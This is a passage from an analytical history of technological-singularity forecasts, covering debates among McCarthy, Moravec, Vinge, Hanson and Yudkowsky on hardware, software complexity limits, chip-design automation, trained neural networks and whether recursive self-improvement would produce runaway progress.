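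McCarthy and Moravec therefore drew opposite lessons from chess. Moravec saw Deep Blue's victory as proof of what AI could do once it had enough computing power. McCarthy thought the program was "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and that a better-designed one would play at the human level with far less computation. The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, because geneticists use fruit flies to study inheritance. McCarthy complained that holding chess contests was like breeding fruit flies to race them.

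Go was a better example for McCarthy. A Go player has to divide the position into parts, analyse each one and then work out how they interact. He thought that programmers did not understand how to do this, and in 2007 he still said that Go programs were very bad players despite considerable effort. Chess programs also lacked this mechanism, but they made up for it by doing thousands, or in Deep Blue's case many millions, of times as much computation.

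McCarthy's rule depends on what counts as a lot of computation. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power of a human brain. If that is right, Deep Blue may have used no more computation than Kasparov did, and the computing power it needed is not evidence that anything was missing. McCarthy seems to have assumed that human thinking takes little computation. A grandmaster consciously considers very few moves, but the brain may do an enormous amount of unconscious work to decide which moves deserve attention.

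The claim about old computers is also almost impossible to refute, because McCarthy claims only that a suitable program exists. If nobody finds it, he can reply that nobody has understood the problem yet. The claim is easier to test against the other theories of what was missing. A program on a PDP-10 could normally address about 260,000 words of memory, or 1.2 million bytes. That is fewer than five bytes for each of Lenat's 250,000 rules, so most of them would have had to stay on a disk until they were needed. If common sense takes as much knowledge as Lenat believed, the computers of the 1970s had too little memory, even if they were fast enough.

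McCarthy also argued that if human-level AI depends on new fundamental ideas, nobody can predict when it will arrive. This directly contradicts the method of Vinge and Moravec, because a chart of computing power can show when a given speed will become affordable but not when someone will have those ideas.

The disagreement among Minsky, Lenat, Brooks and McCarthy is some evidence that nobody yet knew the right design. It is not good evidence that the hardware was sufficient, because the four researchers drew their conclusions from programs on slow machines, which Moravec thought were too weak to test any design fairly. Someone who sees expert systems fail for lack of common sense can reasonably infer that they need more knowledge, but the most practical way to acquire it might be to run a learning program on a much faster computer.

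### Very fast insects

Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998 at Hanson's invitation, made a sharper objection to arguing from hardware alone. He asked readers to suppose that researchers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and that in forty years they would have a million times as much speed and memory. He thought they would get only "a lot of very fast insects".

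A millionfold gain in forty years means doubling every two years, which is a cautious estimate of the hardware trend. A person also has about a million times as many neurons as a housefly. Chislenko's future computer could therefore simulate as many neurons as a human brain has and still contain nothing that thinks like a person. Vinge had made a similar point with his sped-up dog, but he continued to trust the hardware trend.

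Chislenko saw two ways better designs might arise. People could invent them, at human speed, or computers could evolve them by producing many variants and keeping the best. He thought evolution had great promise but would often be slow or dangerous, because each generation needs testing. A spaceship's control system takes a long time to test, and trying thousands of random variants in a nuclear power plant would be dangerous. Moravec's side of the argument could still be right where a computer can run the tests itself, as in a board game or an accurate simulation, because faster hardware then does help to find better designs.

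He also suspected that people extrapolate whichever curve is exciting at the time. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now plotting computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

Vinge accepted that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, but replied that hardware still deserves special attention because powerful computation is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. This is a fair answer to the giraffe argument, since nobody had a similar reason to care about the energy curve. It is a weaker answer to Chislenko's objection about insects, because he was questioning how strong that connection is.

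### One discovery and a lot of spare hardware

The view that design is the bottleneck can support a forecast of very abrupt progress. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's idea on the Extropians email list that September. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen and later became known for his warnings about AI, made the boldest claim. He wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could have a machine with transhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that.

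He thought the work would probably take ten years with substantially less computing power than a brain has. He believed a large share of the existing internet would provide enough computing power, so humanity could reach the Singularity without any technical progress outside his own field. He added that he was not necessarily the only person who could do the work.

The internet connected roughly 37 million machines in the middle of 1998. If each ran at 100 MIPS, about the speed of a new personal computer in 1997, their combined speed was 3.7 billion MIPS, or 37 times Moravec's figure for the brain. But the connections between them were slow, and Moravec had already lost most of the power of a CM-2 to communication delays inside a single cabinet. So Yudkowsky's plan would have needed a design that could be split into millions of parts that rarely communicate.

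The argument for an abrupt transition is the same as for Vinge's software lag. If the right design is the last thing to arrive, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and a single discovery then lets AI use all the surplus computing power at once, to think faster or to run more copies.

McCarthy's opinion implies that this surplus was much larger than Vinge's did. A PDP-10 ran at about one MIPS, and an ordinary personal computer in 2007 ran at more than 10,000. If somebody had then found a program that could think at human speed on a PDP-10, a personal computer could have used it to do a day's thinking in under nine seconds. McCarthy did not draw this conclusion. He thought that an AI system might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that nobody had yet built one good enough to begin.

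One reason to expect a smaller jump is that the first working design will probably be inefficient. If it needs a thousand times as many operations as the best possible design, the personal computer of 2007 could run it at only ten times human speed. The rest of the surplus would become available gradually, as people or machines made the program more efficient.

The jump also depends on whether the design arrives all at once. McCarthy's missing ideas might arrive together if there are only a few of them. Minsky thought that "the secret of intelligence is that there is no secret", only hundreds of mechanisms that each do part of the work. Researchers would presumably add these one at a time, as Cyc's staff had to do with their facts. Brooks's humanoid would have learned from people at human speed, however fast its processor was, although its builders could have copied what it learned into other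 robots. Hanson read the history of AI as a long accumulation of small insights and thought Yudkowsky was counting on a few big ones. Many small pieces can still produce a sudden change if they are of little use until the last one is in place.

Yudkowsky had very little evidence for his five-year estimate. In the post he gave his own confidence as the reason ("Because I, personally, think I can do it"), and he had no working program. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also weakens his case. When that project began, physicists already knew that uranium atoms split and release energy, so money and engineers could do most of the remaining work. McCarthy thought AI still lacked its fundamental ideas, and a large budget cannot guarantee those within five years. Nobody gave Yudkowsky the project he asked for, so his claim was never tested, and he later disowned much of what he wrote in this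 period.

The argument about surplus hardware is much stronger than his timetable, because it depends only on the premise that computers are already fast enough. Anyone who accepts that premise and thinks a single discovery is missing should expect the discovery's effects to be more sudden the later it comes.

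## The claim that humans cannot build beyond a certain complexity

Anyone who expects a sudden jump from spare hardware assumes that somebody will eventually find the missing design. Vinge took seriously the more pessimistic possibility that human designers might be unable to make systems work beyond a certain level of complexity. If a human-level machine lies beyond that limit, computers could keep getting faster without anyone ever building one.

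People have made at least three different claims about such a limit:

- programmers cannot manage ever larger programs;
- chip designers cannot sustain the hardware trend unless they automate design;
- a mind cannot design another mind as capable as itself.

Each of the claims about chip design, large programs and minds could be true while the others are false. Engineers might automate chip design but be unable to write other large programs. Even if programmers could write programs of any size, they might not know how to program a mind. And if the claim about minds is true, some of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence remain open, since intelligence amplification starts from an existing brain.

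### Why large programs are hard to write

The classic case for the difficulty of software comes from Fred Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks), who managed development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's 1960s mainframes. The system was late and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from ten people to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, which can mean 110 times as many conversations.

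In "No Silver Bullet" (1986), Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, for example an awkward language or a long wait for a shared computer. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, because programmers have to decide exactly what the program should do in every case and make all its parts agree. Brooks thought software was especially complex for its size because programmers merge similar parts into one, which leaves hardly any two alike. A larger program therefore has more kinds of parts, while a larger building may just have more floors.

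If accidental difficulties take up a fraction a of the work, then removing all of them speeds it up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a).

Removing accidental difficulties can bring a tenfold gain only if they take up at least nine tenths of the effort. Brooks doubted that their share was anywhere near that high, because better languages and faster computers had already removed the worst of them. He predicted that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

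Brooks's claim is about the rate of progress, and it doesn't imply a size beyond which programming becomes impossible. He advised teams to start with a small program that works and grow it, and to buy existing software where they could. He thought hardware was the exception, since no other technology had ever improved so quickly. On his account, software would fall further behind hardware every year. That counts against Vinge's dates, but it leaves open whether someone will eventually build a superhuman intelligence.

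### Von Neumann's threshold

The claim about minds resembles an older one about machines, that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann said he thought this was true of simple machines, but that above a certain threshold of complexity a machine could build its equal, or something better. The older claim seems natural because a machine has to contain a complete plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. If the claim were true of all machines, each generation would be simpler than the one before.

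His argument uses three devices. The first builds any machine from a written description, and the second copies descriptions without interpreting them. The third, a controller, runs the builder, then the copier, and gives the copy to the new machine. If the whole assembly receives a description of itself, it builds a second assembly and gives it a copy of that description. Because the copier duplicates the description, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

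If the description also includes an extra device, the offspring will have that device too. A chance change in that part of the description passes to later generations, so machines of this kind can evolve to become more complicated. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring.

Von Neumann's argument refutes the idea that a product must always be simpler than its maker. However, his machine follows a description that somebody else supplied, and people who doubt that a mind can design its equal ask where that description would come from. The physicist Emerson Pugh is credited with the best-known version of this objection, which is that if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. This assumes that one person has to understand the whole design at once, and that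 nobody can make a thing without understanding it. Several participants in Hanson's 1998 discussion rejected one or both assumptions.

### Vinge's stalled future

In 1993 Vinge expected that if computers were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work". Engineers need software to lay out and check a chip with millions of transistors. If they cannot write software that handles more complicated chips, hardware will stop improving.

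It is odd that automating chip layout should depend on how much computing the brain's neurons do, since the two have no obvious connection. Vinge may have assumed that automating the design would take something close to human intelligence, so that if machines couldn't reach that level, they couldn't do the design work either. He didn't say so, and the later history of chip design counts against that assumption.

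Vinge drew more on Gunther Stent's picture of a comfortable society in which progress has ended than on his reasoning. Stent, a molecular biologist, argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* that progress limits itself because prosperity weakens people's drive to achieve, and sciences such as his own answer their main questions and run out of new ones. The people in Stent's society stop because they have lost interest or finished the work, whereas those in Vinge's want to continue but can't. Hanson invited Stent to join the 1998 discussion, but Stent was not among the thirteen people who sent comments.

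In his own comments, Hanson quoted Vinge as saying that without superintelligence "programs would never get beyond a certain level of complexity". The words are not in the 1993 passage about stalled progress or in Vinge's interview with Kelly. They may come from a 1997 interview with Vinge by the philosopher Max More and Natasha More. The quotation describes a ceiling on complexity, which is the strongest form of the claim about programmers.

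Vinge offered a weaker form in his replies to the commentators, which were online by 2 September according to Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*. The barrier that then seemed most likely to Vinge was something he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory:

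effectiveness = k × log(hardware).

Each doubling of computing power then improves software by the same amount. If a thousandfold gain in computing power makes software ten points better, the next thousandfold gain adds only ten more points, although it adds a thousand times as much computing power as the first. Software keeps improving under this rule, but exponential progress in hardware produces only steady progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had not explained how to measure effectiveness.

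Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why thinking machines had obviously been impossible. They would point to decades of large systems that had gone "down in flames". The first famous example would be the year-2000 problem, which arose because many programs stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. No single fault was hard to fix, but the faults were scattered through countless programs that exchanged data, and he compared the experience to being "nibbled to death by rats".

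Two weeks later, in the email discussion that included Finney and colleagues, Vinge sorted the possible futures into no Singularity (or none that anyone would recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He then ranked more specific outcomes from most to least probable, though he said that betting was "really foolish now":

1. a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning vast numbers of small processors that communicate with one another;
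2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that people and their machines are merging into a single superorganism.

Vinge did not give probabilities for the list, so second place might mean anything from nearly even odds to fairly unlikely. He did not include an AI that researchers build on purpose in the places he filled in, even though he separately listed AI as having a high chance of causing a hard takeoff. The top two outcomes also depend largely on whether people find a way to produce large systems other than engineering them, and he came close to predicting both answers.

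Vinge set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* in a universe where, as he put it in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999), "very large software problems can't be solved". He thought most people believed they lived in a universe like that, where computers would keep getting smarter but there would always be things they could not do. Vinge was convinced that software complexity was the main obstacle to intelligent machines, though he did not rule out overcoming it. He found some hope in open-source projects, in which thousands of programmers work together over the internet. He told Salon that the network was removing "frictions" that had kept people from collaborating. If so, it was reducing the coordination effort that Fred Brooks had complained about.

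### Hardware and software in equilibrium

At the USENIX conference for computer professionals, Vinge (2005) presented stalled progress as one of four scenarios, under the title "Legacy Software Forever". In the second, the world loses its computers because their semiconductors fail, for example after an electromagnetic pulse attack. In the third, the Singularity arrives, and in the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome that was not a disaster.

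The stall could begin with hardware engineers running out of inventiveness, or with programmers finding that they could not manage complexity above some limit. Programs would become more bloated for less and less benefit, and enormous projects would fail. Eventually physics and materials science, which depend on better computing, would flounder too, and hardware would level off. Programmers would then have to choose between digging through old code and reinventing it. Vinge joked that some naive programmers might be relieved to have time to "do things right" at last.

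Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) added an economic mechanism. In his scenario, projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Demand for advanced chips then falls because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would let them continue. He called the early part of this scenario the "Age of Failed Dreams".

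This is a better argument than the one from 1993. It depends only on the claim about programmers, because hardware progress can stall for lack of customers however well engineers automate chip design. Vinge also expected simple and highly regular hardware, such as data storage, to be the last to stagnate. This prediction would help to identify the cause, because such hardware is the easiest to design and should keep improving the longest if complexity stops progress.

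The same talk used air traffic control to illustrate how automation might fail spectacularly. Human controllers occasionally direct one aircraft into another, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at the same time. That risk might keep people from adopting such a system even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

### Groups, firms and designs without designers

Hanson replied to Vinge that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, the same is not true of humanity collectively. Groups already understand things that no member understands alone and manage systems that no single person could. He saw no reason for individual limits to halt progress. He even thought that future "individuals" might be simpler than people are, which would make it easier for a human to understand the systems around them.

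In the discussion with Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he had heard that nobody could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet firms produced both. He concluded that people had already created superintelligences, in the form of companies, markets and the laws that let strangers cooperate. A chief executive may have an ordinary mind, but other people have already done an enormous amount of processing on the decisions that reach the executive.

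Excel is better evidence against a complexity limit than the 747, because it has more of the interdependence that Brooks considered essential to software. Boeing counts about six million parts in a 747, but half of them are fasteners, and the aeroplane's sections can be designed largely separately. The engineers who design the landing gear need to know the loads it must bear and the space it must fit into, but they can ignore the wiring in the galley. A change in how Excel stores a number might affect hundreds of functions that other people wrote.

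Hanson's claim is still too strong. A firm can handle more complexity than a person only if it can divide the work into parts that people can do without constantly consulting each other. Any limit for groups would depend on how well the problem divides, and nobody in 1998 knew how well the work of building a mind would divide. But Hanson and Sullivan did show that one person's capacity doesn't set the limit, which greatly weakens Pugh's remark.

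Another reply is that evolution produced the human brain without a designer, so something that complex can arise even if no mind or group of minds can work it out in advance. Chislenko had warned that evolving software would often be slow or dangerous, but Vinge agreed that such methods were the way past the limit, and he proposed a test. If people kept creating systems by deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful hardware began to run programs developed by biological, non-deterministic methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described as if they were animals.

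Vinge thought this a better test than counting failed projects, because some large projects would fail in either future. He even expected people to trust such systems with their lives. He thought the biological approach would probably be more reliable for something extremely large and complex, and people had long relied on dogs despite their unpredictability.

In 2005 Vinge gave more detail, dividing future software into three kinds. Programmers would be able to prove mathematically that some programs were correct, but probably only very restricted ones. They would engineer many others in the usual step-by-step way. The rest would be "Mongo Projects", very large systems that people badly want but cannot specify, although the customers are sure they will recognise success when they see it. He expected programming these to become an exercise in evolution, embryology, training or sociology.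 The resulting systems would waste far more computing power than even the most extravagant programmers of 2005 did, and the source of the waste would be harder to find.

### How chip designers kept up

By the late 1990s the chip industry was worried about exactly the problem that Vinge had described. In 1997 SEMATECH, the American chip makers' research consortium, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 per cent a year, while the number that one engineer could design in a month was growing by only 21 per cent. The industry called this the design productivity gap. On those figures the staff needed for each new chip would grow by

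1.58 / 1.21 = 1.31,

or 31 per cent a year. A chip that took 100 engineers would, ten years later, have a successor that took more than 1,400.

Engineers closed most of the gap in three ways. First, they automated more of the work. An engineer describes what a circuit should do in a language similar to a programming language, and software chooses the logic gates, places them on the chip and connects them. Second, they reused designs, so a company making a telephone chip could buy a finished processor design from another firm. Third, they repeated the same blocks many times. The industry's 2011 roadmap estimated that a typical chip for portable devices cost tens of millions of dollars to design and would have cost several billion without the improvements in design methods since 1993.

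In 1998 Sullivan pointed out that engineers were using each generation of chips to design the next. Programs laid out and simulated a new chip before anyone built it, and he doubted that people could have made the chips of the time without their predecessors. He wondered whether Intel's 1995 Pentium Pro, which had 5.5 million transistors, was already too complicated for a person to keep track of on paper. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, more than 14,000 times as many. That is nearly 14 doublings in 27 years. The full design repeats one processor block 144 times, so its engineers did not have to design each transistor separately.

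The prediction that hardware would stall because people could not automate its design was therefore wrong. People automated it with programs that are nothing like a human mind, so the automation did not depend on whether neurons are powerful computers. Complexity still adds work and expense, however. Checking that a design works often takes more than half the effort, and an advanced chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design.

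### The curve that did level off

One measure of hardware performance, clock speed, did level off, only slightly later than Vinge had predicted. Intel's fastest chip for personal computers ran at 66 million cycles a second in 1992 and at 3.8 billion in late 2004, a gain of almost sixtyfold. Intel then cancelled a version that would have reached 4 billion. Twenty years later, the fastest such chips reached about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

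The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor half as large. They can fit four times as many into the same area, C halves, and f can double. If V halves as well, each transistor uses a quarter of the power and the chip gets no hotter. Engineers had followed this recipe for decades. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. With V fixed, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before, and the same area gives off four times as much heat.

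This stall looks like Vinge's scenario, but its cause and consequences were different. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add processors instead of making them faster, which left programmers to solve part of the problem. Many programs gained little because they are hard to divide among processors. Neural networks were among the programs that did gain, because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time.

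The order in which hardware slowed also counts against a complexity limit. Vinge expected simple, repetitive structures to be the last to stagnate. Memory cells are among the simplest structures on a chip, but they were no smaller in the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which entered mass production in 2023, than in the 5-nanometre process of 2020. The more varied logic circuits kept shrinking. This makes sense if physics is the obstacle, since a simple structure that engineers have refined for decades has little room for improvement.

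### Large programs since the 1990s

The year-2000 problem caused few serious failures, after companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. People still argue about how many of the repairs were necessary, but organisations searched and corrected an enormous amount of old, interconnected code by a fixed deadline, which Murphy's Counterpoint would not lead anyone to expect.

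Programs also kept growing. The core of the Linux operating system had about 176,000 lines of code when version 1.0 appeared in 1994, and about 40 million by early 2025. It doubled in size about every four years, much more slowly than hardware improved, but showed no sign of reaching a limit. As Vinge had hoped, thousands of programmers wrote it together over the internet. The number of lines is a poor measure of effectiveness, though. Much of the code is drivers for particular devices, and these are mostly independent of one another, so the whole is less complex than its size suggests.

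The spectacular failures that Vinge listed as a symptom also happened. In 2005, the year of his USENIX talk, the FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, a system for managing investigations, after spending about $170 million on it. But the bureau had a replacement working by 2012, so the task was achievable. The first project had failed because people managed it badly and kept changing its requirements. A failed project is good evidence for a complexity limit only if other teams keep failing at the same job.

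Vinge's guess about mathematical proof has held up better. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for all of Linux would take tens of thousands of person-years, even if someone could write the specification.

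This evidence fits Brooks's view better than the claim of a fixed limit on complexity. Large software remained expensive and late, and it improved more slowly than hardware, but people continued to build larger systems. The evidence is less relevant to machines with human-level intelligence, because nobody knew how to specify one, and more staff or better management would not have helped with that.

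### Training a program nobody could write

Neural networks do not need a specification. Programmers decide how the units are connected and what counts as an error, but training sets the strength of each connection, and nobody knows in advance what most of those strengths will do.

A trained model can be far larger than the code people write to produce it. In 2022 and 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, a program of about 600 lines that can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The trained model has 124 million adjustable numbers, or about 200,000 for every line of Karpathy's code. (The code relies on general-purpose libraries that are much longer.) Most of the model's complexity comes from its training text and the computation used to train it, so no programmer has to design that complexity.

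The results of Vinge's test clearly favor the biological methods. He had given them ten or fifteen years from 1998, and in 2012 a trained network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. He was also right that they would be wasteful. Even the small GPT-2 performs about 250 million arithmetic operations to produce a single word or part of a word, and nobody can say in detail which were necessary.

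Training also weakens the claim about minds. Deep Blue had already shown that people can write a program that plays chess far better than they do, but its builders knew how it chose its moves. People who train a network can give it abilities they could not have programmed and cannot fully explain. They need a way to recognise better performance, as Moravec had argued at the NASA symposium, but they don't need to understand the finished system.

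Training a network spares developers from specifying every part of a system, but it makes faults harder to find and repair. When a conventional program makes a mistake, a programmer can often find the line responsible and change it. A mistake by a trained network may depend on millions of numbers, and further training to remove it can alter the network's behaviour elsewhere. Vinge's hope that such systems would prove more reliable for life-critical work has been only partly borne out. Self-driving taxis use trained networks to recognise what is around them, but airliners still rely on flight-control software that people wrote and checked in the traditional way.

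### Programs that write programs

By 2026 trained networks were also writing conventional software. If human attention limits how complex a program programmers can build, a machine that can keep more of the program in view might get past that limit. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having sixteen copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model work together on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, and the result could compile Linux for three families of processors.

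The compiler produced code that ran more slowly than the output of GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also still needed GCC for one part of starting up a PC. Towards the end of the project, new features and corrections often broke things that had worked before. Machine programmers seem to struggle with growing complexity much as the human programmers Brooks described did, but the size at which one model ran into this problem in February 2026 is a poor guide to the size at which later models will.

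Carlini's agents had unusual advantages as well. Compilers come with large collections of tests, and he could find faults by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of those files. Few projects have a finished product of the same kind to compare against.

Another piece of machine-written software from 2026 has the same advantage. It is a port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Moving a large program to a new language is tedious and error-prone, and the machine has to keep a great many details consistent. But the original already settles what the new version should do in almost every case, so much of what Brooks called the essential work is finished before the port begins. One of Vinge's Mongo Projects would be a harder test, because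 its customers cannot say what they want and there is no earlier version to copy.

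## The case that smarter machines would speed progress only gradually

Some critics accepted that people would eventually build a machine as good at design as a human engineer, and doubted only that runaway progress would follow. Proponents had never given much argument that it would. Good had inferred an explosion from the first ultraintelligent machine in one sentence, and Vinge had written that he saw no reason why it would not happen. In 1998 Hanson tried to get a fuller argument from Vinge and his admirers.

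In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) announced on 17 August that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words. Thirteen responded, and Vinge replied to each of them in writing. Anyone could then join a debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson explained that conversations about the Singularity usually wandered too widely for anyone to examine the idea closely. He had invited Good, Minsky and Moravec, but none of them commented.

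This was the decade's fullest exchange on the runaway itself, partly because Vinge, who had predicted it, had to answer his critics. Vinge remarked that people normally told him a human-level machine was impossible, whereas most of these commentators were ready to discuss what would come after it. Hanson asked on the list why, if so many technologists expected a very fast Singularity, nobody had published a coherent analysis that an editor had reviewed. A shortened version of the discussion appeared as a book chapter in 2013. The library record for Hanson's chapter lists eight authors, but not Yudkowsky, who defended the runaway more persistently than anyone else.

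### What Vinge would defend

Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people were making under the name "singularity": that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that nobody can predict what happens afterwards. Vinge answered that such fast progress was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He supported the idea with his old analogy that machines would outpace people as people had outpaced natural selection. He also denied that anything would become infinite.

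Hanson thought the timing was the central issue. Most people would agree that our descendants might become incomprehensible to us within a billion years, but Vinge expected a similar change within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while brains ran at the same speed. He also pointed out that computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, yet the growth of world output hardly changed.

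The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers had so far supplied too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, but would supply most of it within a few decades if the hardware trend continued. This answers Hanson's point about the twentieth century well, because a computer used only for payroll cannot speed up research much, however fast it runs. Hanson's other fact shows that progress can accelerate without faster brains, but faster brains might still help.

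Vinge did not pursue the question. On 16 September he reduced his position to two claims, neither about speed: that superhuman intelligence seemed likely if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress people would find harder to understand than earlier ones. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the pace of change but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. That is slightly unfair, because Vinge had at least offered his analogy, though he had added very little to it since 1993.

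### Why the work might get harder

Hanson began his own comment with a scenario he thought many people had in mind, in which an engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter and therefore needs less time for the next 1 per cent. If the first improvement takes a month and every later one is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 months, the third takes 1/1.01² months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 101 months, so the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in less than nine years.

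The result depends on the improvements being equally hard. If people make the easiest improvements first, the later ones take more work. For example, if each improvement is 2 per cent harder than the one before, but the engineer becomes only 1 per cent smarter each time, the engineer never stops improving but each step takes longer than the last.

Hanson gave four examples of people becoming more capable without taking off:

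- students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and further years of schooling eventually add less to what a person can produce;
- factory workers get faster with practice, but each further gain takes more practice than the last;
- average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but they rose steadily instead of accelerating;
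- computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but the engineers' tasks got harder too, and Moore's law did not speed up.

The first three examples are fairly weak evidence about machines, because in each case the gains feed back only loosely into the ability to make more gains. A student's brain stays much the same size however much he learns, and a factory worker who has mastered a job does not use the time she saves to improve her own brain. The people whose scores rose were not the ones looking for ways to raise them.

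Chip design is a much better test, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. Hanson seems to have exaggerated a little, because Moravec estimated that the doubling time for computing power fell from two years before 1980 to about one year in the late 1990s. But computers became thousands of times faster over the same period. If the pace of improvement had risen in proportion, the doubling time would have fallen to less than a day.

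### Twenty-four months, then twelve, then six

Yudkowsky thought he could argue for runaway progress without determining how hard the work would be. He and Hanson first argued about this on the Extropians list in November 1996. Hanson wrote that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer over each step, and that people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in the task's difficulty.

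Human engineers, he assumed, double the speed of computers every two years. Now let programs of human ability take over the engineering, and let them run on the computers they design. They also need two years for each doubling, but these are two years of their own thinking time, so each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. This is one of the cases that Good's argument had left open, and the doublings take

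24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months.

Each term is half the one before, so the remaining terms always add up to the last one counted, and the total never passes 48 months. Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after the programs take over. The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes.

The same argument can be written as an equation for computing power, C. Under the ordinary form of Moore's law, C grows in proportion to itself:

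dC/dt = kC.

Its solution is an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals and always stays finite. In the recursive version the researchers also work at a speed proportional to C, which adds a second factor of C:

dC/dt = kC².

If C starts at 1, the solution is

C = 1 / (1 − kt),

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/k. The first doubling takes half that time. Setting it at 24 months puts the infinity at 48 months, as in the series.

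No real computer can be infinitely fast, so at least one assumption must fail before the 48 months are up. The important question is therefore how far computing power gets before something else starts to limit it.

Lorrey (1996), in a reply under the same title, quoted two brief objections from Hanson, who said that computing power is not the same as being smart, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for his assumption that computing power would keep doubling every two subjective years. Lorrey himself only corrected the initial doubling time to eighteen months, which would bring the infinity forward to three years. The same day, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced a web page with a longer version of the scenario, which Hanson quoted from in 1998.

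In *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, posted in June 1999, Doug Jones, who worked for a rocket company, pointed out that a silicon wafer takes several weeks to pass through a chip factory, even for a prototype. He concluded that computing power would probably double no faster than once a month. In Yudkowsky's series, the first five doublings take 46.5 months and the sixth takes three weeks. If the sixth and every later doubling took a month instead, growth would become exponential again, and computing power would no longer become infinite in a finite time. It would still rise about 4,000-fold each year. Jones expected clever machines to try to automate the factory, but he thought this would require a new factory, which people would have to help build.

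Programs can also improve without new chips, and Yudkowsky relied on this for his fastest scenario. In his comment for Hanson, he described a first stage, perhaps a generation long, in which technology and intelligence slowly improve each other. In the second stage, a program rewrites itself, which might take a fraction of a second. Recursive Moore's law does not support this second stage, because it is about faster hardware. How far a program could improve on a fixed computer depends on how inefficient it was at first, and nobody in 1998 had such a program to measure.

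### How much weakening the runaway survives

Moravec wrote down some equations of his own a few months after the discussion. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed:

V = exp(W).

He was thinking of independent inventions. One algorithm might get the same result with half the computation, one processor design might compute twice as much with the same number of gates, and one circuit technology might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as effective. If people add knowledge (W) at a steady rate, computer speed (V) grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, then dW/dt = V, which leads to the same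 equation as Yudkowsky's, dV/dt = V².

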